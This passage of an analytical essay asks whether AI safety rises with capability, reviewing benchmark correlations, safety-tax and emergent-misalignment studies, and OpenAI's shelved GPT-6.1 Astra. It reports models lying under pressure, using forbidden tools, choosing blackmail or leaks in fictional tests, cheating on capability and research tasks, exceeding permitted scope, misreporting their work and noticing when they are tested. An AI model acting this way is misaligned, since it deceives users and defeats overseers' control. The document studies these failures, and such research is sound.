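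The ARC Prize Foundation, which makes the ARC puzzles, was more careful. It defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill that a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Its latest test, ARC-AGI-3, consists of unfamiliar games without instructions, so players have to discover the goal by exploring. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup, where the model keeps its own written notes, and 99.9% in a setup that also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves and condensed long histories. In the second setup, on its highest reasoning setting, Astra needed fewer moves than the median human on 96% of levels. The foundation had expected humans to stay ahead of machines in this kind of efficiency. It calls the result a major milestone but says "we are not claiming that it is AGI", because the games are closed and predictable in ways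 that the real world is not.

Here is what is left of each position if nobody may say "AGI":

| Who | With the term | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Brockman | The AGI era has begun | Astra fills out forms and works through spreadsheets, often at superhuman speed |
| Huang | AGI has arrived | OpenAI trained Astra on 100,000 Nvidia chips |
| ARC Prize | Astra isn't shown to be AGI | Astra learns unfamiliar games about as efficiently as people, but the games are much simpler than the world |
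| Marcus | Huang has no evidence | Ten achievements, named in a bet, that Marcus would require |

Brockman and the foundation have little to disagree about on the test itself, since they accept the same scores and only draw the line for AGI in different places. Marcus's bet depends less on how AGI is defined, because it names achievements that a machine will either manage or not. Forrester complains that Marcus has moved the goalposts, since several of his ten requirements sound more like superintelligence than AGI. That may be a fair criticism of how Marcus uses the term, but it no longer applies if the term is dropped. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that he would eat his hat if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. His prediction doesn't depend on a definition of AGI either, though people may argue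 over what counts as trivial.

Some of the critics' other complaints are also valid. New Savanna's *AGI has NOT been achieved*, a blog post from February 2026, reports an argument by Valerio Capraro, who has written about AGI with Marcus, that people who announce AGI confuse good benchmark scores with the ability to handle new situations. ARC-AGI-3 is an attempt to test that ability, so Astra's results are evidence that Astra can do more than repeat what it has seen, though only within a narrow kind of game.

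Many people, including TNW's own reporters, also made a factual mistake. As TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, they compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, although Sol's score came from the standard setup. The fair comparison is Astra's 62.7% with Sol's 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

None of this shows whether Astra is safe. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes the model as both the most intelligent and the best aligned in the world. The second description would be almost redundant if "intelligent" already included good judgment, so OpenAI seems to be using the word in the instrumental sense. Axios reports that OpenAI found Astra harder to monitor in evaluations of whether it could evade oversight. The company called this decline serious, and it could describe the finding without using the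 term "AGI".

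## Do safety scores rise with capability scores?

In the weakest of its three senses, "safe and capable are the same property" means that safety and capability usually rise together. If they do, it would be no surprise that OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as both the most intelligent and the best aligned model. Researchers can check this claim by giving the same tests to many models. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) developed a method for doing so in *Safetywashing* and applied it to dozens of language models.

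Ren and colleagues titled their paper "Safetywashing," their word for presenting a gain in general capability as progress in safety. Suppose a company trains a larger model, sees its score on a truthfulness test go up, and announces that the new model is safer. Ren and colleagues wanted to know how many safety test scores would have gone up just because the model was larger.

### Two scores for each model

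They start with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each of twelve capability benchmarks, which cover things like school mathematics, medical exam questions and general knowledge. They rescale every column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no benchmark dominates because of its units. The capability score of model $i$ is then a weighted sum of its results,

$$c_i = \sum_j B_{ij}\, v_j$$

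where $B_{ij}$ is its rescaled score on benchmark $j$ and $v_j$ is the weight of that benchmark. The weights are the table's *first principal component*, which means that, among all weights whose squares add up to 1, they spread the models out as much as possible. If models that are good at mathematics also tend to be good at medicine, the score comes out as something like an average.

For the 26 chat models in the study, this single number accounts for 70.8% of the variation in the twelve benchmarks, and the average correlation between pairs of benchmarks is 67.5%. So models that are better at one task are usually better at others, as realists about intelligence would expect. But the models ranged from one with half a billion parameters, which scored −7.56, to Mixtral 8x22B, which scored 4.85. Pluralists could answer that such a large increase in size would improve many separate skills at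 once.

Ren and colleagues then orient every safety benchmark so that a higher score means a safer model, and calculate the Spearman rank correlation between safety and capability. If there are no ties, this is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $n$ is the number of models and $d_i$ is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 for capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 for safety. Four of them are one place out, so the sum is 4 and the correlation is $1 - 24/120 = 0.8$, or 80% as the study would write it. Identical orders give 100% and opposite orders give −100%.

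For comparison, math scores on the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams that test much the same thing, have a correlation of 81.5%. The study treats any correlation below 40% as low.

### Knowing what is right and doing it

These are some of the results for chat models:

| Benchmark | What earns a high safety score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
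| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving the kind of answers people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating people alike in decisions such as who gets a transplant | 33.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Doing less harm in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer that the user favors | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biology) | Knowing less about biological weapons | −87.5% |

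ETHICS scores correlate with capability scores about as strongly as SAT scores correlate with ACT scores. This would not surprise Bostrom or Bensinger, who expect an intelligent machine to know what people consider right. But the more capable models were also more inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear. Their MACHIAVELLI scores tended to be worse too, though usually only slightly, because those scores varied little between models. The study calls this correlation of −49.9% "low", which is misleading if it suggests that there was no relationship. The WMDP result is less informative about conduct, because the benchmark only measures dangerous knowledge and gives a model a lower safety score for having it.

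Ren and colleagues suggest that tests of moral *knowledge* may measure capability while tests of *propensity* measure something else. But they warn that intuitive distinctions of this kind "should never be relied upon or taken seriously", especially without empirical testing.

Their own results on hostile inputs show the reason for the warning. On ANLI, a set of reasoning questions that people wrote to fool earlier models, the correlation with capability was 81.5%. On three sets of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, it was between −28% and −43%. One might argue that resisting trickery is separate from being clever, since even clever people fall for optical illusions. That argument would have applied to both kinds of test and been wrong about ANLI.

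### Shoe size and reading

Shoe size and reading ability are different properties, but they rise together among pupils aged five to sixteen because both increase with age. For language models, the amount of computation used in training could similarly raise both capability and safety scores. It has a correlation of 81.6% with ETHICS scores and 83.1% with TruthfulQA scores, nearly the same as the correlations between capability and those scores. We would therefore see a high correlation with capability whether moral knowledge were part of capability or the two were separate and both improved with more training.

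A low correlation isn't conclusive either, because an unreliable test hides relationships that exist. If $R_x$ and $R_y$ are the reliabilities of two tests, from 0 to 1, and their errors are random and independent, then in standard test theory

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_x R_y}$$

Two tests of exactly the same property, with reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.7, would have a correlation of only about 0.75. Random error weakens a correlation but doesn't tend to reverse its sign. So the −66.8% correlation for sycophancy is stronger evidence against the claim that safety and capability rise together than the weak correlations are, at least for the models of 2024. No correlation, positive or negative, can show whether a machine could be both highly intelligent and murderous.

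Ren and colleagues sometimes conclude more than the correlations support. They define AI safety, within machine learning research, as a set of goals that are "empirically separable" from general capability. This makes safety and capability different by definition, much as other people make them the same by how they define "true intelligence". The definition excludes any benchmark found to correlate closely with capability.

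The rule makes sense as advice to researchers. If larger models will avoid misconceptions anyway, people who care about safety should work on problems that will remain. But a patient who asks about a drug is still safer if a larger model gives her a true answer where a smaller one would have repeated a myth. The company would be wrong only if it claimed to have done something special to protect her. Ren and colleagues also point out that the same growth in capability increases the danger from misuse, so the overall risk may rise even as the answers improve.

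### When the model knows the rule

A man who tells a tourist that the museum is open may be lying, or he may not know that it closed last week. TruthfulQA can't distinguish a lie from a mistake, so a better informed model scores higher even if it is no more honest. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) separates honesty from accuracy by finding out what a model believes and then pressuring it to say something else. The model counts as dishonest if it contradicts its own belief, whether or not the belief is true.

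According to *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), the MASK honesty benchmark has more than 1,500 examples. Some give the model facts in private, with encouragement to tell the user a false story. Others give it a half-finished draft that contains a falsehood, with a request to continue. Larger models were more accurate but no more honest, and many models with excellent scores on truthfulness tests lied readily under pressure. The method assumes, though, that a model says what it believes when it has no reason to lie. That assumption is easier to check for a fact, such as the capital of France, than for the model's opinion of a product.

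In *PropensityBench*, Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025) tested obedience to a rule in a similar way. They gave each model a task and two tools, and told it that both would achieve the same result. They also told it that one tool was off limits and described the damage it would do. The permitted tool always returned an error message that attributed the failure to the system. The model then received up to twelve messages from increasingly senior people, with closer deadlines or larger losses. A model failed a scenario if it used the forbidden tool even once.

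Across twelve models, the average failure rate was 18.6% without the messages and 46.9% with them. OpenAI's o3 did best at 10.5%, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst at 79.0%. When asked directly, the models identified the tool as forbidden in more than 99% of scenarios, so being able to identify the rule didn't ensure that they followed it.

The researchers compared these results with the models' human-preference scores on LMArena. They report a correlation of about 0.10 and conclude that capability is largely decoupled from safety. Their chart and text are inconsistent about whether the more capable models were very slightly safer or less safe. With only twelve models, a standard 95% confidence interval around 0.10 runs from about −0.5 to 0.64. The data are therefore consistent with a moderately strong relationship in either direction, and they don't show that capability makes models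 obey.

The set-up is also severe. The permitted tool never works, so a model can finish its task only by breaking the rule, and it has many chances to do so. The failure rates therefore show what models do when the honest course is to give up, a situation they rarely face so persistently in ordinary work.

### When the model has to notice the danger

An office worker asks an AI agent to book theater tickets for "the product leads" and to log in with "the office credentials". He hasn't said who the product leads are, and the office has several accounts. A careful agent would ask, but most agents guess and start booking.

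This is one of 570 cases in a benchmark called *LPS-BENCH* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026). *LPS-BENCH* tested 13 models with simulated tools. Some cases contain an innocent but vague request, and others contain a trap, such as a harmful goal split into harmless-looking steps. A second AI model read the complete record of each run and judged whether every step was safe. It agreed with human judges on 202 of the 210 runs where the humans agreed with each other.

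Here the more capable models, those better at following instructions, generally had higher safety rates, most clearly among the proprietary ones. In the cases with traps, Claude 4.5 Sonnet was safe 96% of the time and Llama 3.1 8B only 3%. The test measures conduct, so it shows that conduct can improve with capability, even though the earlier studies might suggest otherwise. *Safetywashing* had warned against concluding that it never does.

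Part of the link between safety and capability scores comes from the benchmark counting inefficient planning as one of its nine kinds of safety risk. An agent is marked down on safety if it wastes time and money by doing jobs one after another when it could have done them together. Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 96% on this risk but only 6% on vague requests like the theater booking. The benchmark also leaves out runs that broke down for technical reasons before anything unsafe happened, which affects some models more than others.

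Another part of the trend may come from the companies' choices. Llama 3.1 70B has almost nine times as many parameters as Llama 3.1 8B, but its safety rate was 5% on both the vague requests and the traps, hardly better than the smaller model's. GPT-5 was safe in 31% of the cases with traps, and its successor GPT-5.1 in 82%. Such a large jump between neighboring versions suggests that OpenAI changed something besides general ability, though we can't tell from the scores what it was. Chen and colleagues mention safety training as a likely reason for the trend.

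LPS-Bench and PropensityBench may both be right, because they test different things. PropensityBench states the rule, so its scores mostly reflect what a model does once it has recognized that something is forbidden. In LPS-Bench, the model has to notice the trap by itself, and more capable models notice more. But PropensityBench also tests recognition to some extent. When it gave the forbidden tools harmless-sounding names and left the warnings in place, the failure rate of OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 15.8% to 59.3%, so the model had apparently been relying on the names.

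*HearsayBench* (Iranmanesh, Lotfi and colleagues, 2026) also tests whether models notice dangers, in this case when giving personal advice. It contains 400 messages written as if from people whose circumstances rule out the usual solutions, and the model must infer those circumstances. In one, a North Korean teenager asks about a suspicious device, and models advise contacting the local authorities. An AI judge scored 15 models from 1 to 5 on several qualities, including how safe the advice would be to follow. No model averaged more than 3.08 for safety.

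In the paper's heading "Safety Does Not Follow Capability", "capability" is the economist Amartya Sen's term for what a person is really able to do, and the capability score measures whether the user could act on the advice. The paper's overall score, which combines the other qualities and leaves out harm, is closer to a measure of a model's general ability. Across all 15 models, the published figures give a rank correlation of about 0.87 between the overall score and the safety of the advice, but among the eight models with the best overall scores, the correlation is only about 0.15.

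Both figures are correct, but the figure of 0.87 is little help in choosing between today's best models. Similarly, tall people are far more likely to become professional basketball players, but height is a poor guide to which professionals are best. The weakest models in the study misinterpreted users' messages and gave dangerous advice. The leading models interpreted most messages correctly, and further improvement made their advice more practical and better phrased but not much safer. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on whether users could act on its advice, but 0.09 lower on safety.

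Most of these studies fit the idea that capability helps a model notice danger but helps much less with what it does afterward. However, this sort of distinction looks convincing once the results are known. A proper test would classify new benchmarks before anyone ran them, then check whether the correlations matched the predictions.

### The same answers scored differently

In the safety benchmark R-Judge, a model is given records of what AI agents did and labels each one safe or unsafe. Of the 571 records, 52.7% are unsafe. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety, or Just Capability?* that a model that labels every record unsafe, and so never misses an unsafe one, would get a respectable score.

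Its headline measure is the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the model's "unsafe" verdicts that are correct) and recall (the share of unsafe records that it catches):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Suppose a program answers "unsafe" every time without reading anything. It catches every unsafe record, so its recall is 1. Its verdicts are correct 52.7% of the time, so its precision is 0.527, and

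$$F_1 = \frac{2(0.527)}{1.527} \approx 0.69$$

Wang and colleagues had valid results for 21 models. Five of them scored lower than this, between 0.30 and 0.57, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. Balanced accuracy avoids the problem by averaging the success rates on safe and unsafe records, so the program scores 0.5, the same as a coin flip.

The choice of measure also affects whether safety seems to rise with capability. Across 20 models, scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, had a correlation of 0.76 with the F1 score on R-Judge and 0.71 with balanced accuracy. The correlation was only 0.16 with the share of harmless records that a model correctly called harmless, even though all three calculations used the same answers. More knowledgeable models were better at spotting danger but hardly any better at avoiding false alarms.

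*Safetywashing* has a similar example about calibration, which means having the right amount of confidence. One forecaster says 60% every day and is right on 60% of days, and another says 90% and is right on 90%. Both are perfectly calibrated. The Brier score, which measures the average squared error of a forecast, is the sum of a calibration error and a term that depends on how much the outcomes still vary. With no calibration error, only the second term remains:

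$$0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.24 \qquad\qquad 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$$

The second forecaster gets the better (lower) Brier score because she knows more about the weather. Across chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a measure of calibration error alone. A company that reported its model's Brier score as evidence of good calibration would mostly be reporting that the model got more answers right.

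A scoring rule can also make incompetence look like safety. AgentHarm, another benchmark that Wang and colleagues examined, gives agents harmful jobs and scores how much of each job they complete. By this measure, an agent that tries to commit fraud and fails is as safe as one that refuses. The safest of the 18 models tested on all three main benchmarks was Llama 3.1 8B, which had nearly the lowest score on a test of graduate-level science. We can't tell from its AgentHarm score how often it refused and how often it failed. On R-Judge, it called 96% of the harmless records unsafe, so it probably didn't rank safest because it was good at recognizing danger.

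### Twenty-one models, then forty

Wang and colleagues also tested whether models would blackmail someone or leak secrets in fictional scenarios, a test that depends much more on conduct than on knowledge. Each model made 100 decisions. Mistral Large chose to blackmail or leak in 85 of them, and OpenAI's o3-mini in one.

Across 21 models, the correlation between capability and avoiding acts such as blackmail was −0.44, so the more capable models tended to behave worse. More capable models tended to do better on a separate test of customer service tasks, where the correlation between capability and success was 0.60.

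The researchers then added 19 more models. The correlation was 0.07 among the new models alone and −0.16 for all 40 together. This doesn't establish that developers had fixed the problem. The 95% interval for the change between the two panels ran from −0.25 to 0.78, which includes zero, so the relationship may not have changed at all. Wang and colleagues had already found that such correlations can be unstable. In their first seven models, those that were better at recognizing harmless records on R-Judge tended to do worse on AgentHarm, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they drew seven models at random from the 18, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

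The correlation between capability and resistance to jailbreaks instead rose, from 0.08 on the original models to 0.34 on 41 models, with an interval from 0.03 to 0.60. So even among tests of what models do, more capable models may be somewhat better at resisting jailbreaks but no better at resisting temptation.

A model's developer seems to matter more to its safety scores than its capability score does. When the researchers compared models from the same company, the correlation between capability and avoiding blackmail or leaks averaged −0.14, close to zero. After they adjusted for capability, differences between companies accounted for about a third of the variation in how models ranked on this test, and more than half on the jailbreak test. This suggests that training choices affect conduct, although the companies also differ in other ways and most had only a few models in the study.

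The scenarios were fictional, and Wang and colleagues ran each model only once on each test. They measured capability with two knowledge exams, which may not measure the planning and persistence that make an agent dangerous. Their results don't support the claim that more capable models behave better in general, and they give little support to the claim that capability makes models behave worse.

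### Cheating on the capability test

A capability score can also contain a judgment about conduct. METR, a research organization, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half of the time. In June 2026, METR gave three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. The figures are for the same work and differ only in how METR scored cheating. METR doesn't regard any of them as robust.

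An invented example shows why scoring can matter so much. A model attempts 100 tasks that would each take a person two days. It solves 40 properly, fails 40, and passes the other 20 by exploiting a flaw in the test. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 40%. If the examiner discards the tasks on which it cheated, the rate is 40 out of 80, or 50%. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 60%. Under these three rules, two days is respectively beyond, exactly at and within the model's time horizon. If success falls only slowly as tasks get longer, a small change in the success rate can move the horizon a long way.

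None of these scoring rules is obviously right. Finding the flaw took skill, so someone who wants to know what the model could do to an opponent may want to count it, but a customer who needs working software wouldn't. The two senses of "intelligence" therefore correspond to two ways of scoring the same test, and the customer's way gives lower scores for misbehavior. A study that used the customer's scores would find that capable models behave better partly because models that misbehaved had already received lower capability scores.

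Suppose the developer now trains the model to admit when it is stuck, and the 20 cases of cheating become 20 honest failures. Its success rate is then 40% under every rule. The customer sees no change in capability. But an examiner who had counted every pass sees a drop from 60% to 40% and might conclude that honesty made the model less capable, although it can still do everything it could before.

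## Can capability change while values stay the same, and the reverse?

If capability and good values were one property, training that changed either would always change the other, just as a room's temperature can't rise in Celsius without rising in Fahrenheit. Researchers can check this by giving a model the same tests before and after further training. This comparison is better evidence than correlations across many models, because models from different companies differ in dozens of ways, while two versions of one model may differ only in the extra training.

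If a model became more capable without becoming safer, or safer without becoming more capable, the two properties would have to be distinct, provided the tests were accurate. But if both changed together, they might still be distinct, because training adjusts millions of numbers at once and a change made for one purpose can easily have other effects.

### What safety training costs

*Safety Tax* (2025) followed reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer, through two rounds of training. The first round improved their reasoning but made them less safe. The second made them safe again but worsened their reasoning. Safety and reasoning moved in opposite directions in each round, which couldn't happen if they were the same property.

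*SAVeR²* (2026) defines this safety tax as a drop in a model's reasoning score. If $J(\theta_0)$ is the score before safety training and $J(\theta)$ is the score afterward, the change is

$$\Delta = J(\theta) - J(\theta_0)$$

and the model has paid a tax if $\Delta$ is negative. Unlike the alignment tax at the wire factory, which came from ruling out harmful plans, the safety tax makes a model worse at harmless problems that no rule forbids it to solve.

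*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the tax as a loss that safety training will "inevitably" cause, so its definition includes a prediction. The survey also reports that researchers have reduced the tax, though a slight loss remained. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a method that, during safety training, freezes the parameters most important for reasoning. If methods like this work, much of the tax comes from clumsy training and can be avoided without giving up safety.

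Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, did the reverse experiment, training models for capability and watching what happened to safety. They trained four small models on harmless tasks and asked them 1,840 unsafe questions before and after. Another model judged which answers were harmful. These are the results of training on grade-school math problems:

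| Model | Math accuracy, before and after | Harmful answers, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-1B | 9.7% → 35.8% | 9.4% → 11.2% |
| Llama-8B | 45.9% → 68.5% | 5.1% → 6.9% |
| Qwen-4B | 57.7% → 72.8% | 27.0% → 8.5% |
| Qwen-8B | 44.4% → 76.8% | 6.8% → 7.0% |

Accuracy rose sharply in every model. Harmful answers became slightly more common in the two Llama models, hardly changed in Qwen-8B, and fell by more than two thirds in Qwen-4B. Qwen-8B comes closest to a change in capability with no change in values, but some of its gain may have come from learning how to present an answer rather than from learning math. It started with a lower score than the smaller Qwen model, and the researchers say that differences in answer formatting may have led them to underestimate performance.

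They also tried SafeLoRA, a method that adjusts the new training to preserve the changes that originally made the model safe. In Llama-8B, it cut harmful answers from 6.9% to 3.2% and lowered math accuracy by less than one point. The safest version they found cut harmful answers only a little further, to 2.5%, but its accuracy was 18 points lower. They chose that version without regard to accuracy, so a better compromise may exist. In both Qwen models, SafeLoRA could improve math accuracy and safety together. When they trained Qwen-8B on science questions instead, even the most accurate SafeLoRA version was worse on both. The effect of safety measures on accuracy evidently varies, and is sometimes positive.

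After Qwen-4B trained on multiple-choice questions, the judge rated 49% of its answers to the unsafe questions as harmful, up from 27%. This is poor evidence that skill and safety decline together, because models trained this way often answered the unsafe questions with a single letter too, and the judge called many of these answers unsafe. A model that replies "C" when someone asks how to make a bomb has lost skill without becoming malicious.

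### Ten faults and three exams

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, reported letting AI agents do the safety training. The agents, built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, tried to correct ten faults in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking. Each method they proposed could train a model for about half an hour on one chip. For each safety benchmark, the researchers calculated how much of the possible improvement the method had achieved:

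$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}$$

A model that goes from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half of the gap to 1.0. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of the fraction closed across several benchmarks. This mean is zero if any benchmark fails to improve, so an agent couldn't do well by improving one and neglecting the rest.

The leading methods reduced all ten faults on benchmarks the agents had never seen, and the methods chosen for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap for deception. It writes in its summary that the agents found these fixes "without degrading capabilities".

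The study's appendix reports less reassuring results from tests of each model's general knowledge, math and ability to follow instructions exactly. Knowledge scores stayed level or rose for eight of the ten faults, and math scores did so for seven, though math fell by 10 points in the model trained against reward hacking. Instruction-following scores fell in all ten cases, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. These models passed the study's capability check because it could miss drops of up to roughly 11 to 13 points. The researchers write that the check "rules out a collapse rather than certifying that capability is unchanged".

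Each of these falls could be chance, but it is hard to believe that all ten were. If the training had no effect on instruction-following, and the results were independent, the probability of ten falls out of ten would be

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{10} \approx 0.001$$

The results weren't fully independent, because the ten cases involved only five original models. But even five falls out of five would have only about a 3% probability by chance, so the study did not hold capability constant.

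These results are still hard to reconcile with the idea of a single property, since conduct improved while knowledge mostly stayed the same. The score that fell may not measure only capability. Barak counts reliably following an instruction as part of alignment, so he could say the training made the models better aligned in some ways and worse in another.

In a separate test, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. Training on about 2,400 examples, made from simple templates and public datasets, raised the early version's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. That is too few examples to teach a model much chemistry, so the early version probably already knew most of what it needed to behave well, and the training changed how it used that knowledge.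 The researchers caution that the audits behind these scores are only proxies for behavior in real use, and that they didn't test whether the improvement would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

The agents were skilled at correcting dishonesty, but the researchers still caught them cheating on 39 of the 1,601 methods, usually by re-running the same model in the hope of getting a better score by chance. None of the methods reported in the results came from cheating.

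Capability can also change without training. Anthropic describes another study in which teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than individual agents did.

### Training on insecure code

The best evidence that capability and values are entangled comes from an experiment by Jan Betley and colleagues (2025), which *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarizes. They trained several models, including GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, on examples in which an assistant writes code with security holes. The models learned to write insecure code, but also began to give toxic and otherwise troubling answers to prompts unrelated to programming. This effect, called *emergent misalignment*, didn't appear when the training examples contained secure code or presented the insecure code as educational.

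When a model learns to do its job badly and then starts to behave badly in general, someone who thinks a dangerous machine isn't truly intelligent could see this as evidence that good work and good conduct are linked inside the model. Aristotle might have expected the same link in a person.

The other interpretation is that the models' values changed while their competence survived. A programmer who hides a security hole in otherwise acceptable code is committing sabotage, which takes skill. How strongly the experiment supports this interpretation depends on how much general ability the models kept, since a model can lose much of its ability and still be fluent and toxic.

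The educational examples are the best evidence for which interpretation is right. They also contained insecure code but did not corrupt the model, so learning to do poor work is not enough to corrupt it. The difference is that a user who asks for insecure code to study gets what he wants, while hiding a flaw in ordinary code betrays the person who asked for it. One kind of harmful conduct therefore seems to be linked to other harmful conduct rather than to skill.

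A third possible explanation is that safety training has only a shallow effect, which any further training wears away. The subtitle of *Re-Emergent Misalignment* suggests this when it says that narrow training "erodes" a model's safety alignment. Vishnubhotla and colleagues mention it as a reason why even harmless training may weaken a model's safeguards. But erosion alone doesn't explain why training on secure code did not have the same effect.

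*Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* repeated the insecure-code training with GPT-4.1, then had the misaligned model generate number sequences. The researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, and trained another model on the rest. The second model could become misaligned too. Number sequences don't teach a model to program badly, so a model's values can evidently get worse without any training in bad work.

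Chen, Wen and Kirchner found that good habits, unlike these bad ones, don't reliably spread. When their agents improved a model on a single safety benchmark, the improvement didn't generalize, and the researchers warn that correcting one fault can make another worse. "Good values" may therefore be several properties, which makes it less likely that they and capability are a single property.

### Wrong in the same way or wrong at random

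These experiments are easiest to interpret if a model has fairly stable values that training can change or leave alone. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) examined whether models' mistakes look like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal or more like random blunders.

Suppose a bus driver is supposed to stop at a mark on the curb but always stops three meters past it. A second driver stops three meters past the mark half of the time and three meters short of it the other half. Their average squared error is the same, but the first driver's error is all *bias* and the second driver's is all *variance*. In general,

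$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance} \qquad\qquad \text{incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}$$

The first driver has an incoherence of 0 and seems to be aiming for the wrong target. The second has an incoherence of 1.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of models on science, general knowledge, programming and safety questions, usually asking each question at least 30 times. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors were. The difficulty of the questions did not fully explain this, because longer answers to the same question were also more incoherent, though about as accurate.

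As Qwen3 models got larger, their errors on easy questions became more coherent. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed the same or increased with size, though the researchers call that trend noisy.

A larger model can be more incoherent without being more erratic. Suppose a third driver starts with a bias of 4 meters and a variance of 4, so his error is 20 and his incoherence is 20%. After a month of practice, his bias is 1 and his variance is 2. His error has fallen to 3, but his incoherence has risen to 67% because his bias shrank faster than his variance. When the researchers trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step toward a goal, bias also fell faster than variance as the networks got larger.

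Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a bad goal. If they are right, many systems have no clear place on Bostrom's graph of intelligence and final goals, because a model that does something different on every attempt may not have a stable goal to hold constant. This counts against imagining every advanced AI as a paperclip maximizer that relentlessly pursues one goal. It also doesn't support the view that intelligence brings good judgment, because a system that is excellent on average could still occasionally do something as harmful as deleting a hospital's records.

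However, most of the questions had a known correct answer, and we can learn little about a system's goals from its errors on a science exam. The researchers also don't believe that badly specified goals played a meaningful part in their tasks. They worry that where developers reward the wrong thing, variance would shrink as models improved, and most of the remaining error would come from pursuing the wrong goal. The paperclip machine is an example of that problem.

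Users can also make a system more coherent by combining several attempts. Averaging $E$ independent answers reduces the variance to $1/E$ of its original value. This works for exam questions, but a system that acts in the world often can't undo what it has done and try again.

### The model that OpenAI didn't release

In September 2026, OpenAI abandoned its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. The new model was better than its predecessor at completing complex tasks but worse at staying within users' limits, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report. It sometimes continued with a task without asking permission, or used outside tools when this could be unsafe. It was also less reliable at explaining what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that "for anything regarding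 safety and alignment, there's a trade-off" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

The trade-off had not appeared in the previous release. OpenAI tested whether models facing difficult or impossible tasks would go beyond their authorized target. Without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time. The more capable GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI says its alignment improvements for Astra ranged from pre-training data to the grading used in reinforcement learning, so it doesn't attribute the better conduct to greater intelligence alone.

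OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes it as intended to be the company's most capable model for complex professional projects. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that it performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. So within a few months, greater capability came first with better conduct, then with worse, and then with roughly similar conduct.

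This is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment. The versions may differ in ways that OpenAI hasn't described, and when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, it still planned to investigate what caused the regression. The results also come from the company's own tests, and GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognizing when it was being tested, so it may behave worse than GPT-6 Astra outside tests even where their scores are similar.

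Some of GPT-6.1 Astra's improvement may have come from trying harder, which is a change in propensity rather than capability. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that the model had less "model laziness", a tendency to give up when a task became hard. The same persistence could have helped it finish difficult jobs and made it keep going when it should have stopped to ask. Jain told the Journal that it remains difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles.

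A defender of value-laden intelligence would say that GPT-6.1 Astra was not more intelligent than its predecessor. If a builder finishes a kitchen by knocking through into the neighbor's house and then misleads the owner about what he did, we wouldn't call him intelligent for finishing it. OpenAI itself decided that GPT-6.1 Astra wasn't good enough to release, and its launch page for GPT-6 Astra had presented understanding what users intend as part of being well aligned.

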